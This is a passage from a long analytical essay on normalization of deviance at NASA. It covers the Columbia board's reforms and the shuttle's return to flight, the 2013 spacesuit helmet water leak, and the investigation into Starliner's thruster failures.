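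Neither destroyer was nuclear-powered, so Naval Reactors had no authority over them, and SUBSAFE covers only submarines. The collisions don't count against either program's record, but they make it hard to attribute those records to military discipline or a general Navy culture of safety. They also show that lessons taught in one part of an organization may not protect another. The surface fleet had certifications too, but the commanders who could waive them for a ship were the same ones who needed that ship at sea.

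## NASA's return to flight, 2003 to 2006

The Board published its report on August 26, 2003, giving NASA an official account of normalization of deviance in its shuttle program. The shuttle did not fly again until July 2005, so NASA had almost two years to act on the report.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next launch. Its recommendations on organization followed the Navy's example of separating technical authority from cost and schedule. Most importantly, the board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, which would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also look for trends, check that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly, a decision the shuttle's own managers had made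 about the STS-112 foam in October 2002.

The Board also wanted headquarters to control and fund the shuttle's safety staff, and it wanted the Integration Office to cover the whole shuttle, including the orbiter. As written, the plan was close to the *rule attached* degree of awareness. Any departure from a requirement would trigger a rule that someone not responsible for meeting a launch schedule had to approve it.

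The Board urged NASA to look "relentlessly for the next eroding O-ring, the next falling foam". It wanted the organization itself to change because it expected the vigilance that follows an accident to fade. Such changes take time, so NASA only had to produce a detailed plan for them before it flew the shuttle again.

### What NASA built

Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell as the independent technical authority in August 2004, according to NASA. By the end of the year, the agency's chief engineer held the role and delegated it to senior specialists through formal warrants. NASA (2007) reported that the warrants covered 26 critical areas, including all the shuttle's major systems, and that the holders were funded separately from the programs they judged. NASA issued new management rules in March 2007, and two months later its final return-to-flight plan described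 the old structure "for historical purposes only".

NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers could review the work of programs they didn't belong to. The Mission Management Team began meeting every day during flights, and it ran 13 simulations between November 2003 and May 2005. Engineers who briefed the team had to explain their uncertainties and any dissent, and a C-shaped table replaced seating by rank.

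NASA removed the shuttle's foam bipod ramps and installed heaters to keep ice off the fittings. It added launch cameras and gave the crew a boom with sensors for inspecting the heat shield in orbit. If the crew found damage they couldn't repair, they could wait on the space station for a rescue shuttle, so managers could no longer argue, as Linda Ham had, that pictures of damage were useless.

### Vaughan's advice

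At O'Keefe's press conference the morning after the report came out, the first question was whether he had read Diane Vaughan's book. He replied that everyone at NASA was reading it. NASA soon invited Vaughan to dinner at headquarters with its senior officials, though she suspected the agency was mostly responding to the press.

Vaughan suggested that NASA pay sociologists and anthropologists to work throughout the agency and report regularly on its culture. New ones would replace them every year, before they absorbed the habits they were supposed to notice. The proposal was sensible because insiders rarely see their own deviance. But Vaughan wrote that two administrators "didn't get it". As the dinner broke up, they remarked that an engineer who had raised concerns before Challenger and his counterpart on Columbia had similar personalities, and asked why NASA couldn't just change its engineering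 personnel.

That October she spoke at a retreat for 40 of NASA's top leaders. O'Keefe had publicly promised to "fully comply" with the Board's recommendations, but an administrator told the attendees that headquarters was looking into what it meant to "legally comply". Her talk led to a two-hour discussion, and the audience voted to continue the next morning. Leaders of the shuttle and station programs then listed flaws in the agency's culture and agreed that headquarters was the main obstacle to safety.

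The space station's program manager wanted to try Vaughan's idea, and she wrote a proposal in January 2004. By then headquarters had asked for bids on an agency-wide study of culture. It gave applicants three weeks, later extended by ten days, and wanted data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan saw in this schedule the same production pressure that the Board had criticized. In February the station manager dropped her smaller study because he feared political trouble within the agency if its results conflicted with those of the larger one.

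According to Vaughan, NASA made her book required reading at retreats and workshops. At least some of its managers had therefore reached the *term taught* degree of awareness before the shuttle flew again.

### Twelve out of fifteen

In June 2003 O'Keefe asked two veteran astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to lead an outside panel judging NASA's progress, the Return to Flight Task Group. Two years later, the panel concluded that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The other three were to stop the tank shedding debris, to toughen the orbiter, and to be able to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. The panel counted the recommendation on organizational change as met because it required only a plan.

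The tank's engineers had met the shuttle program's debris limits, but the program later learned that the orbiter could withstand less than those limits assumed. The group concluded that the tank could still shed debris capable of critical damage, though this was much less likely than before. Its technical panel dissented and thought that NASA had done what the Board intended. Astronomy's *Panel* (2005) quotes James Adamson, a former astronaut in the group, as saying that the damage to Columbia "couldn't happen again" because NASA had removed the source of the foam, and he was right about the bipod ramps.

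Seven of the 26 members added a much harsher statement to *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They praised the workforce but argued that its leaders had let "best effort" replace requirements. When a requirement proved hard to meet, NASA treated it as a goal, a habit that reviewers had also found in the Navy's SUBSAFE program in the 1980s. Managers kept setting launch dates a few months away, so engineers chose whatever they could finish in time. Some said they would have chosen differently if they had known they had two years. Ralph Roe of the new Engineering and Safety Center formally asked the program to pause so that others could evaluate its debris models. The program ignored him, though the center later carried out a limited review.

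The seven also found that NASA still treated past flights as proof of safety. The program had decided not to pursue possible ice damage to doors on the orbiter's underside because ice had never done critical damage there. They called this "smugness substituting for knowledge". They added that NASA's human spaceflight programs did not use Challenger as a case study. That is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account, unless only the managers who went to retreats were given the required reading.

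The seven said they had written all this before the shuttle flew in July 2005. William Readdy, who had led the return to flight, complained that they had rewritten it after liftoff, according to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005). Michael Griffin, who had replaced O'Keefe that spring, had the statement attached to the group's final report because omitting it would have made NASA look unwilling to hear criticism.

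### STS-114 and the ramp NASA kept

Discovery lifted off on July 26, 2005. Just over two minutes later, a piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, a protuberance air load (PAL) ramp, but missed the orbiter. The tank had two of these long wedges, which shielded a cable tray and some pressurization lines from the airflow. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that the piece weighed about one pound, compared with 1.67 pounds for the one that destroyed Columbia.

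NASA had put the PAL ramps at the top of its list of foam to recheck because they were so large, and it had sketched designs for tanks without them. The ramps had shed foam on two early flights, but NASA had changed them after the second, STS-7, and had seen no losses since. Because of what it called their "excellent flight history", NASA chose to gather enough data to justify keeping them. Engineers dissected similar ramps, ran tests, and scanned the ramps on Discovery's tank with two new imaging methods, which showed no unacceptable defects.

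That was far more work than had gone into the two slides used to clear STS-113. But the flight history was weak evidence for much the same reasons as before, including the many flights without usable pictures. The ramp had also changed, because workers had cut away 10 of its 38 feet to reach a joint underneath, then sprayed on new foam. STS-114 was also the first flight on which the PAL ramps used a foam called BX-265.

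The most likely cause was cracking from the strain of filling the tank with extremely cold propellant. NASA had not looked for it. Launch crews had twice filled another tank, originally meant for this flight, without flying it. Engineers later found large, deep cracks in its PAL ramp, but none in the ramps of a tank that had never been filled. The shuttle discarded its tank on every mission, and NASA realized that in 24 years it had never examined one after filling it. Discovery's ramps were scanned before its tank was filled, so the scans could not have shown such cracks.

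NASA later wrote that the large pieces had come off when they posed little risk. But the PAL foam came off 127.1 seconds after launch, and by NASA's analysis foam remained a critical threat until 135 seconds, when the air became too thin to drive it into the orbiter with dangerous force.

This time NASA saw the foam loss at once and took it seriously. It classified 11 losses from the flight as In-Flight Anomalies, grounded the fleet, and sent two tanks back to the factory for engineers to take apart. In orbit, managers used the new pictures to assess the heat shield, and a spacewalker removed two strips of filler sticking out between tiles. The next shuttle did not launch for more than 11 months.

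### STS-121 and the no-go votes

NASA removed the PAL ramps before the next flight. Wayne Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia and now managed the shuttle program, called this the largest aerodynamic change since the shuttle first flew, according to *NASA's Next Shuttle to Fly Without Ice Frost Ramp Fix*. The tank still had 37 ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam over the brackets that held the lines and cable tray, and three of them had shed foam on STS-114. A new design failed in the wind tunnel, so NASA kept the old one, again partly because of its flight history. Hale preferred to make one change at a time. That was reasonable, because a badly designed replacement could shed more foam or let ice form.

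The largest piece known to have come off an ice/frost ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, enough to destroy the orbiter if one hit the wrong place at the wrong time. Engineers rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", which meant they expected such a disaster if NASA flew about 100 more times with that design. Harwood reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a risk that NASA formally classified as unacceptable. Hale could not accept such a risk himself and had to refer it to NASA's senior management.

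About 250 people attended the Flight Readiness Review, which ended on June 17, 2006. Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted "no-go". They wrote this by hand on the official certificate, adding that because the foam did not threaten the crew, they did not object to the launch. O'Connor explained that the risk was unacceptable for the shuttle program to take, but that the administrator had the authority to accept it.

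Griffin decided to fly. At a briefing published in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), he disputed the word "probable" because the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had not caused either of its two losses. This was a poor argument against the rating. If "probable" meant an even chance of the ramps causing a disaster over 100 flights, there would still be about a 45 percent chance of flying 114 times without such a disaster. At that rate, the chance of one in the 16 flights he had in mind would be only about one in ten. The engineers could have been right about the design even if Griffin was right that the shuttle would probably retire before the ramps caused a disaster.

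Griffin also had better arguments. The models predicted more trouble than NASA had seen, and he called this a "red flag" that nobody understood the foam well enough. If debris damaged Discovery, its crew could live on the station for about 82 days, and Atlantis could be ready to launch in roughly half that time. He therefore believed he was risking an orbiter and the program's future, but not the astronauts. But Atlantis would have the same ramps, and O'Connor acknowledged that NASA would have no time to change them and would need to think hard before sending a rescue flight.

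The shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and Griffin said openly that he did not want caution in 2006 to force NASA to fly six missions in the last year. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17.

### Had NASA learned?

A critic could say that NASA repeated its mistake on the first flight after the Board's report. It trusted a foam ramp largely because it hadn't seen that ramp fail recently, and it did not know how filling the tank affected the foam. After the ramp failed, NASA again used flight history to justify flying with the ice/frost ramps. At the June briefing, Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, showed reporters pictures of past foam losses from those ramps and said they "should not be surprised" by more. NASA had closed foam anomalies as "in-family" on much the same grounds in the 1990s.

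The chief engineer, who held the role of independent technical authority, voted against the launch, but it went ahead. Griffin described the votes of his staff offices as "advice". In the Navy's SUBSAFE program, an objection like the chief engineer's would have been enough to stop the process. Griffin replied that an agency that flew only when everyone agreed would not need an administrator. That is a fair point about leadership in general, but the Board had wanted to take some technical decisions away from people responsible for the schedule.

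Vaughan's theory, however, describes people who no longer see a deviation as dangerous. In 2006 NASA's engineers called the risk unacceptable, two senior officials signed their names to that judgment, and the administrator publicly explained why he was overruling them. This looks more like a risk NASA knew it was taking than like normalized deviance. Knowingly taking a risk can still be reckless, but people can argue about it, limit how often they take it, and prepare a fallback, which managers had not done in 2002.

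The old ramps stayed in use longer than first suggested, though. Griffin had spoken of flying them "a few times", and Hale hoped to start putting a new design on tanks that fall. By May 2007 NASA planned to first fly an interim version on STS-120, which launched that October after five flights with the old ramps.

It is hard to tell how much the term contributed to the changes. Hale, the head of the shuttle program, mentioned Vaughan's book at the June briefing, but he did so because six weeks of argument over the wording of the risk rating had reminded him of how process-oriented she found engineers to be. When O'Connor and Scolese explained their votes to Harwood and other reporters, they talked about cracks, models and the need for a redesign, not about having recognized normalization of deviance. A formal rating sent the decision to Griffin, and O'Connor and Scolese held posts that allowed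 them to object to it. The Board, which Vaughan had influenced, deserves some credit for strengthening those posts, although the Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office ten years before she introduced the term.

NASA flew 22 shuttle missions between Columbia's loss and the program's end in July 2011 without losing another crew. If the risk had stayed at its earlier level of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those missions safely. Removing the bipod ramps had also made the shuttle safer, and that improvement didn't depend on anyone at NASA knowing about normalization of deviance.

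## Water in a spacesuit helmet, 2013

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA's astronauts kept making spacewalks from the International Space Station in suits designed for the shuttle. On July 16, 2013, ten years after the Columbia board's report, the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano nearly drowned in one of these suits.

The fullest account is *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), the report of a NASA Mishap Investigation Board chaired by Chris Hansen, the station program's chief engineer. EVA, for extravehicular activity, is NASA's term for a spacewalk.

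### Two spacewalks in a week

On July 9, Parmitano and the American astronaut Christopher Cassidy came back from a spacewalk. When the crew removed Parmitano's helmet, they found between half a liter and a liter of water in it. Cassidy had seen none when the two were face to face at the hatch, so the crew concluded that the water had leaked in while the airlock refilled with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward with his chin near the valve of his drink bag, and he thought he had seen some water escape. The bag held just under a liter, which roughly matched the amount in the helmet. Mission Control accepted this explanation and told the crew to use a new bag next time.

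Two questions might have exposed the mistake: how much Parmitano had drunk, and whether the water was cold. Any water he had swallowed could not have leaked, but some people on the ground heard him say "I didn't drink at all", and others heard "I didn't drink it all". Several team members later said that cold water would have ruled out the bag. It was also Parmitano's first spacewalk, and he assumed that droplets and fog on the visor were normal when coming back in, even though nobody had mentioned them.

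The next spacewalk was a week away. Controllers thought a formal anomaly investigation would take a lot of work, get in the way of their preparations and probably turn up nothing. More than one of them later wished they had called a time-out.

On July 16, the carbon dioxide sensor in Parmitano's suit failed 38 minutes into the spacewalk. Six minutes later he reported a lot of water on the back of his head and said he didn't think it came from his drink bag. When controllers asked whether it did, he began to doubt himself, then said firmly that it did not and drank what was left in the bag. Three minutes after that denial, the flight director still thought the bag was the likely source.

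Controllers ended the spacewalk 23 minutes after Parmitano's first report. They had little practice at ending one early, because simulations were expensive and trained many people at once, so instructors rarely cut them short. As Parmitano made his way back alone, the sun set, and water covered his eyes and nose and disrupted his radio. He felt his way along the cable of his safety tether. Popular Science's *NASA Could've Prevented The Near-Drowning Of An Astronaut* quotes his later account, in which he wrote that he couldn't be sure his next breath would be air. When the crew removed his helmet, it contained an estimated 1 to 1.5 liters of water.

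The investigators wrote that the ground team "performed admirably" given what it knew. The station's own chief engineer led the investigation, which may have made praise more likely, but there is a good case for that judgment. The controllers ended the spacewalk without knowing where the water came from, and spending more time on diagnosis might have killed Parmitano. In 2003, by contrast, Columbia's managers wanted proof of danger before they would ask for a photograph of the shuttle.

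### How the suit failed

A fan in the suit's backpack circulates oxygen past the astronaut. Moisture from breath and sweat condenses in a cooling unit called the sublimator, and a spinning drum separates this water from the gas so the suit can reuse it. Rector, Rossato and colleagues, who included engineers from the suit's manufacturer, found that a mixture of silica and silicates had blocked all the drum's holes. Water spilled into the ventilation system, and the airflow carried it to the helmet.

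The drink bag could have leaked at most a liter, but the backpack's tanks held more than four. By blaming the bag, controllers had also underestimated how bad the leak could get.

Engineers had expected that amount of water in the ventilation system to stall the fan, as it did on the ground. In orbit, the water apparently clung to the walls of the fan housing and flowed past the fan. They had also expected any water that reached the helmet to run down the visor. Instead, surface tension held it around the vent behind Parmitano's head until it touched him and spread over his face. According to Scientific American, Hansen said this combination of weightless water and a complicated machine was impossible to test on the ground.

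That excuses the mistake about the fan better than it excuses the rest. NASA's written analysis of how the suit could fail already included a fault that would release up to 10 pounds of water into it, and listed the consequence as "potential helmet fogging". People at NASA knew that weightless water clumps and sticks to surfaces, but nobody had applied this to a helmet someone was wearing. NASA had last redone the analysis from scratch after Challenger. In 2013, budget cuts stopped an effort that should have led to a major review.

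### What had become normal

NASA's investigators named five root causes, by which they meant organizational factors that would have prevented the close call if someone had removed them:

1. The station program emphasized using as much crew time as possible for science, so people assumed that it would refuse requests for time to check equipment.
2. People believed that drink bags leaked.
3. Flight controllers saw the anomaly process as a lot of work and were reluctant to start it.
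4. Nobody had applied what NASA knew about weightless water to a leak from the backpack.
5. "The occurrence of minor amounts of water in the helmet was normalized."

The small amounts of water mostly came from the sublimator, when the suit failed to collect all the condensation. Engineers called this carryover. It was a known hazard, because water could fog the visor or wash its soapy anti-fog coating into an astronaut's eyes, which was very painful. But it had never caused a serious close call. Suit 3005 let through so much water that people called it the "wet" one. In August 2010 it had a golf-ball-sized blob of water in its helmet, and its carbon dioxide sensor failed. It was still aboard the station in 2013.

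The sensors failed so often when damp that the rules let a spacewalk continue without a working one. They usually failed near the end of a long spacewalk. On July 16 one failed after 38 minutes, and although some people noticed how early this was, nobody connected it with a large leak. The report's appendix on human factors uses the phrase "normalization of deviance" for both the sensor failures and the water.

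NASA had also relaxed its standards for maintaining the suits. On the shuttle, technicians serviced a suit after one to three spacewalks. For the station, NASA lengthened the interval to a year, then to two years in 2002, three in 2007 and eventually six. It justified the longer intervals with tests and extra cleaning, but the station's water varied in ways NASA hadn't anticipated in its tests. Parmitano's suit failed after about three years and six uses. The program kept a "contamination book" of debris that it considered acceptable in suit parts, which the investigators criticized as an unwarranted acceptance of abnormal conditions.

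Normalization explains the slow reaction on July 16 better than it explains the decision on July 9. On July 9, the crew remarked on how much water there was, and nobody thought that half a liter was ordinary carryover. They blamed a leaking drink bag instead. Investigators found no record of a drink bag leaking more than droplets during a spacewalk, so people were treating a rare problem as a familiar one. In Vaughan's sequence, engineers analyze an anomaly before they accept it. Years of harmless water may have made everyone less curious about the source of this water, but the main error on July 9 was a wrong diagnosis that nobody checked.

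### Foam and water compared

The reasoning about water still followed the reasoning about foam quite closely.

| Step | Foam | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Small events do no lasting harm | Damaged tiles, which workers repair | Droplets, fogging and stinging eyes |
| An explanation makes them familiar | Poor venting of the foam | Carryover from the sublimator |
| A larger event gives a warning | STS-112, October 2002 | The spacewalk of July 9, 2013 |
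| People find a reason to continue | The risk is no worse than before | The drink bag leaked |
| Investigating first would cost time | Delays to station flights | Delays to the next spacewalk |
| The problem returns | Two missions later | On the next spacewalk |

NASA had a written rule against shedding foam and kept excusing violations of it, but it had no flight rule for large amounts of water in a helmet. A checklist on the astronaut's cuff had an entry for "excessive water", but its only instruction was to contact Mission Control, which had no instructions for what to do next.

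The people who decided not to investigate also held different positions. After STS-112, senior managers turned down specialists who asked for an In-Flight Anomaly. After July 9, nobody asked to investigate, because people lower down expected the program to refuse them the crew time. The investigators pointed out that these people were in effect making risk decisions for the whole program without knowing what its managers would have chosen. An independent technical authority is little help here, because it can only overrule decisions that reach it.

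For spacesuits, NASA had not fully followed the Columbia board's advice to have an independent body decide what counted as an anomaly. Safety staff made that decision for most of the station's government-supplied equipment, but the EVA Office, which managed the suits, made it for its own hardware. The investigators called this a conflict of interest, though they found no evidence that it had caused a problem. The office also funded the group that reviewed the suits' safety.

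### The response

The investigators made 49 recommendations, none of which was to teach people about normalization of deviance. Because people had come to treat water in the helmet as normal, the investigators told the station program to document and investigate every instance of free water or contamination in a suit. They also wanted flight rules for water in the helmet, hazard reports that mentioned asphyxiation, a full review of the failure analysis every two years, and simulations that could end early. Staff who thought they needed crew time were to ask the program and let it decide.

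The rule about free water is close to the *rule attached* degree of awareness because its trigger is clear. But it only requires an investigation. It doesn't require spacewalks to stop in the meantime or name anyone who can stop them. It also adds to the work that controllers had been trying to avoid.

The old habits continued just after the close call. Within ten days, the crew dried out the suit with a vacuum cleaner, following a procedure that nobody had tried on a working suit on the ground. The suction opened a valve on the emergency oxygen supply and drew pure oxygen into the electric vacuum cleaner, which could have started a fire. Staff again said they had felt pressure to use the next available crew time. NASA did not open an anomaly report, reasoning that the hardware had worked as designed.

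NASA stopped all but emergency spacewalks. According to *Spacesuit Leak That Nearly Drowned Astronaut Could Have Been Avoided*, it intended to address the 16 most urgent recommendations before resuming regular spacewalks. When a cooling pump on the station failed that December, astronauts had to go out before anyone knew where the silica had come from. A team of specialists first reviewed the suits' histories and the replaced parts, and judged three suits fit for at least three spacewalks each. As with the shuttle launch of July 2006, NASA knowingly took a risk it had examined beforehand.

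### Who used the term, and when

In the investigators' account, nobody mentioned normalization of deviance until after Parmitano's helmet had filled with water. Their interviews were confidential, so someone may have raised it earlier, but if so it didn't lead to an investigation. During the inquiry, the former astronaut Mike Mullane volunteered to talk to the investigators about the concept, and they thanked him in the report. When NASA published the findings in February 2014, William Gerstenmaier, its head of human spaceflight, said that studying small events was how the agency prevented disasters like Challenger and Columbia. According to Universe Today, Hansen told reporters that nobody had hidden anything and that people had not understood how serious the leak was, which is very much how Vaughan had explained Challenger.

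The term therefore helped NASA describe the problem afterwards, but there is no sign that it helped anyone notice the problem in time. The incident is only a weak test of whether teaching the term works, because NASA had assigned Vaughan's book to managers at retreats and workshops, while the people who assessed the water were astronauts, flight controllers and engineers. Nobody has established how many of them knew the term.

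Even if everyone involved had known the term "normalization of deviance", it might not have helped them much on July 9. They thought a drink bag had leaked, and replacing it wouldn't have felt like tolerating a deviation. They needed to ask how they knew it was the bag. The day after the second spacewalk, the crew filled Parmitano's drink bag, pressed on it and found no leak. The same check a week earlier might have raised doubts.

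### Water again, 2022

On March 23, 2022, astronauts returning from another spacewalk found a thin film of water, 8 to 10 inches across, inside a helmet. *ISS EVA80 EMU Water in the Helmet Failure and Associated Analytical Response* reports that NASA opened an investigation and worked on short- and long-term measures so that spacewalks could resume. The most likely cause was sublimator carryover, because the suit had to remove an unusually large amount of moisture.

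NASA's behavior had changed, since people there had considered carryover normal before 2013. If the film was a millimeter thick, it contained 30 to 50 milliliters, about as much as the golf-ball-sized amount of water in 2010 and at most a tenth of what the crew had blamed on a drink bag in 2013.

The recommendation to investigate all free water may explain this, but so may NASA's continued reminders of Parmitano's close call. By 2019 Hansen was managing the EVA Office, and his talk *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* (2019) included a part called "EVA 22, what did we miss?" In either case, NASA could have learned to take water in helmets seriously, as it learned to watch O-rings after Challenger, without getting better at noticing the next problem it had come to see as normal.

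## Starliner's thrusters and Orion's heat shield, 2019 to 2026

No one is known to have mentioned normalization of deviance until after water had filled Luca Parmitano's helmet in 2013. In two later cases, people brought up Challenger and Columbia while NASA could still change its mind. In August 2024 the agency had to decide whether two astronauts should return to Earth in Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thrusters had failed on the way to the space station. In early 2026 it had to decide whether to send four astronauts around the Moon in an Orion capsule with the same kind of heat shield that had lost chunks of material on an earlier flight. NASA brought Starliner back without its crew and flew Orion with a crew, and both capsules landed safely.

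### Thruster failures on three flights

NASA wanted two spacecraft that could take crews to the space station, so that it could keep flying if it had to ground one. In 2014 it gave fixed-price contracts to SpaceX for Crew Dragon and to Boeing for Starliner. NASA was buying flights rather than spacecraft, and it supervised the companies less closely than it did on programs whose hardware it owned.

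Starliner's service module, which it discards before re-entry, has 28 small thrusters for steering. If a thruster appears to be malfunctioning, the software stops using it. On the first uncrewed test flight, in December 2019, the software stopped using ten thrusters. According to *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter from NASA's administrator to the agency's staff, an error in the capsule's mission clock made it fire its thrusters far too much, and it ended up in the wrong orbit.

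NASA and Boeing set up a review team, which NASA asked to examine two coding errors and a loss of radio contact. The thrusters were not a main subject, which was understandable because the clock error seemed to explain why they had been overworked. But the thrusters' failures were also a clue about what heavy use could do to them.

During a countdown in August 2021, 13 of the thrusters' 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut, and Boeing had to replace the service module. The second uncrewed flight reached the station in May 2022, but three thrusters at the rear of the service module failed on the way.

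According to Isaacman, investigators of the two flights often stopped at the immediate cause and applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". Some of the diagnoses were wrong. He did not say which of these happened with the three thrusters from 2022. NASA had used "unexplained" in much the same way in 1992, when it closed its anomaly for the gouges in the wing of Atlantis.

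The thrusters had a more basic problem with heat. Engineers qualify a part by testing it under the conditions it will meet in flight. NASA's later investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), found that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA accepted this risk for the first crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and the investigators concluded that NASA had mischaracterized its severity.

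This is close to Vaughan's sequence. The thrusters might exceed a limit, some of them failed on two flights, and the capsule came home both times. Boeing and NASA had explanations for some of the failures, but nobody had tested whether heat was a common cause. Starliner also had spare thrusters, so people could easily see a few failures as what the spares were for.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched aboard Starliner on June 5, 2024, for a mission of about eight days. As they approached the station the next day, five thrusters failed, all at the rear, where the three had failed in 2022. Starliner could no longer move forward and had only limited control over which way it pointed. The crew and Mission Control got four of the five working again, and the capsule docked. The investigators praised the decision to keep going, because backing away or heading straight home might have made the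 thruster problem worse.

### The decision to send Starliner home empty

That July, engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground in patterns that imitated the flight. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) reported that the engineers had reproduced the loss of thrust, and that the company and NASA were preparing the case for bringing the crew home in the capsule. The tests suggested that a Teflon part in a valve had swelled in the heat and blocked the flow of oxidizer. The housings around the thrusters also got much hotter than expected.

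The thrusters had to hold Starliner steady during the engine burn that would take it out of orbit. Boeing was confident they would. NASA's engineers now had a plausible explanation for the earlier failures but couldn't predict how long the thrusters would work before failing again. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, gave this uncertainty as one of his main reasons for not putting the crew aboard, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

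On August 14, while the decision was still open, reporters asked how the process differed from the one before Challenger and Columbia. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*, Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, replied that program managers had once decided nearly everything themselves. NASA now had three technical authorities outside its programs, for engineering, safety and health, with their own people on the Starliner teams. DeLoach said he was "hyper-focused" on "combating organizational silence", and that this was one reason the decision was taking so long.

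Ten days later, NASA announced that Starliner would return without a crew. Bill Nelson, then the administrator, said that the agency had lost two shuttles because its culture did not let information come forward. He had flown on the last shuttle mission before Challenger was lost, and Bowersox had been living on the space station when Columbia broke up.

Every NASA organization polled that day favored an empty return, including the technical authorities and the Commercial Crew Program, which was responsible for Starliner. Wayne Hale, the former shuttle manager who had tried to get pictures of Columbia, told SpacePolicyOnline that he was "a little surprised" by this. Unanimity can mean that the evidence is clear or that nobody wants to object. Nobody objected at the end of the Challenger teleconference, for example. But in the Starliner poll, most of the voters had wanted a different result.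 Bowersox said they had really hoped to bring the crew home on Starliner, and that until a week earlier he had thought they might get the answers they needed.

In August 2024 NASA decided not to bring Starliner's crew home in the capsule because it was uncertain about the risk. Senior officials said publicly that the shuttle accidents had influenced how they decided. Columbia's managers had taken the lack of proof of danger as a reason to carry on, so the Starliner decision is some of the best evidence so far that remembering the accidents can help.

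The decision was also much easier than the ones before it. Wilmore and Williams were safe on the station and could come home in a Crew Dragon. They stayed about nine months, and two other astronauts lost their seats, but NASA didn't have to choose between using Starliner and abandoning the crew. It might have made the same choice if no shuttle had ever been lost, simply because it had a spacecraft it trusted more.

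The same day, NASA Watch, a website that often criticizes the agency, asked in *Boeing Starliner* (2024) whether the safety culture NASA had developed after Columbia had worked, and answered, "Yes. Full stop."

### The investigation of 2026

In February 2025 NASA commissioned an independent team to investigate the flight. The team finished its report in November, and Isaacman released it on February 19, 2026. He classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. That category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but an accident can also qualify by causing more than $2 million in damage. The Space Review noted that it also covered a NASA plane's recent landing without its wheels down, in which nobody was hurt.

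Isaacman wrote that Starliner's most troubling failure was "decision making and leadership", not hardware. The report named three root causes:

1. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and never learned enough about the spacecraft to judge it.
2. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions they were qualified for.
3. The Commercial Crew Program wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk to get them.

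Schedule pressure made these problems worse. In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. For about two-thirds of that time, a thorough test of the thrusters would have seemed to threaten a launch only months away. Some members of the Return to Flight Task Group had described the same problem in 2005, when shuttle engineers kept choosing whatever they could finish before the next date.

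Shortly after the August 2024 decision, Steve Stich, the manager of the Commercial Crew Program, told reporters that there was some tension but that he wouldn't call it a yelling, screaming kind of meeting. The report, which is based on 66 interviews, describes more conflict. Several people brought up the unprofessional behavior in meetings without being asked. One recalled yelling, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment" they had been in.

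Some people told the investigators they felt they had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Roger Boisjoly had complained of the same reversal after Challenger. Others thought leaders in the program and at Boeing presented the data too optimistically, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto (2026), a management scholar who had studied how organizations play down ambiguous threats, saw in this report many of the problems he had found in the earlier mission he analyzed.

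DeLoach's effort to combat silence succeeded only in part. Staff doubts reached the people making the decisions, unlike during Columbia's last flight. But staff still found it unpleasant and difficult to raise them, even though the agency's safety chief was publicly encouraging them to speak up.

The failure to declare a mishap in 2024 is more worrying because it suggests that rules can't replace vigilance. NASA had written criteria for declaring one. By Isaacman's account, Starliner had lost control near the station and the costs were a hundred times the Type A threshold. Nobody declared a mishap, partly out of concern for the program's reputation, and the program at first investigated itself. The criteria were clear, but the people they would embarrass could avoid applying them, much as Lawrence Mulloy had waived his own launch constraint for the O-rings.

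NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought that declaring a mishap or close call soon after docking would have clarified who was in charge of deciding how the crew returned. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, the panel recommended that NASA make its criteria "unambiguous" about when it must declare one.

Isaacman had reasons to be blunt, since his predecessors had made the decisions and he had flown to orbit twice with SpaceX, Boeing's competitor. But the investigators finished their report before he took office, and its findings are at least as harsh as his letter.

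NASA has since been more cautious. Isaacman promised not to put another crew on Starliner until engineers understood and corrected the technical causes. As of September 2026, NASA did not expect astronauts to fly on it before 2028 (Wall, 2026, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*). *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gave January 2027 as the date for an uncrewed cargo flight.

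### Late decisions and early ones

The 2024 and 2026 verdicts on Starliner's safety culture are easier to reconcile if we separate the decisions they cover. NASA Watch judged the choice made on August 24, 2024. The investigators also looked at the years before launch, when people closed anomalies without finding their causes and accepted thrusters that might overheat.

The August decision was highly visible. Two well-known astronauts were waiting in orbit, reporters were asking about it every week, and the question had a yes-or-no answer. The situation also resembled the shuttle accidents as people remember them, with worried engineers, managers under pressure and a final meeting. Anyone who knew the story of Challenger could see whose mistakes they might be about to repeat.

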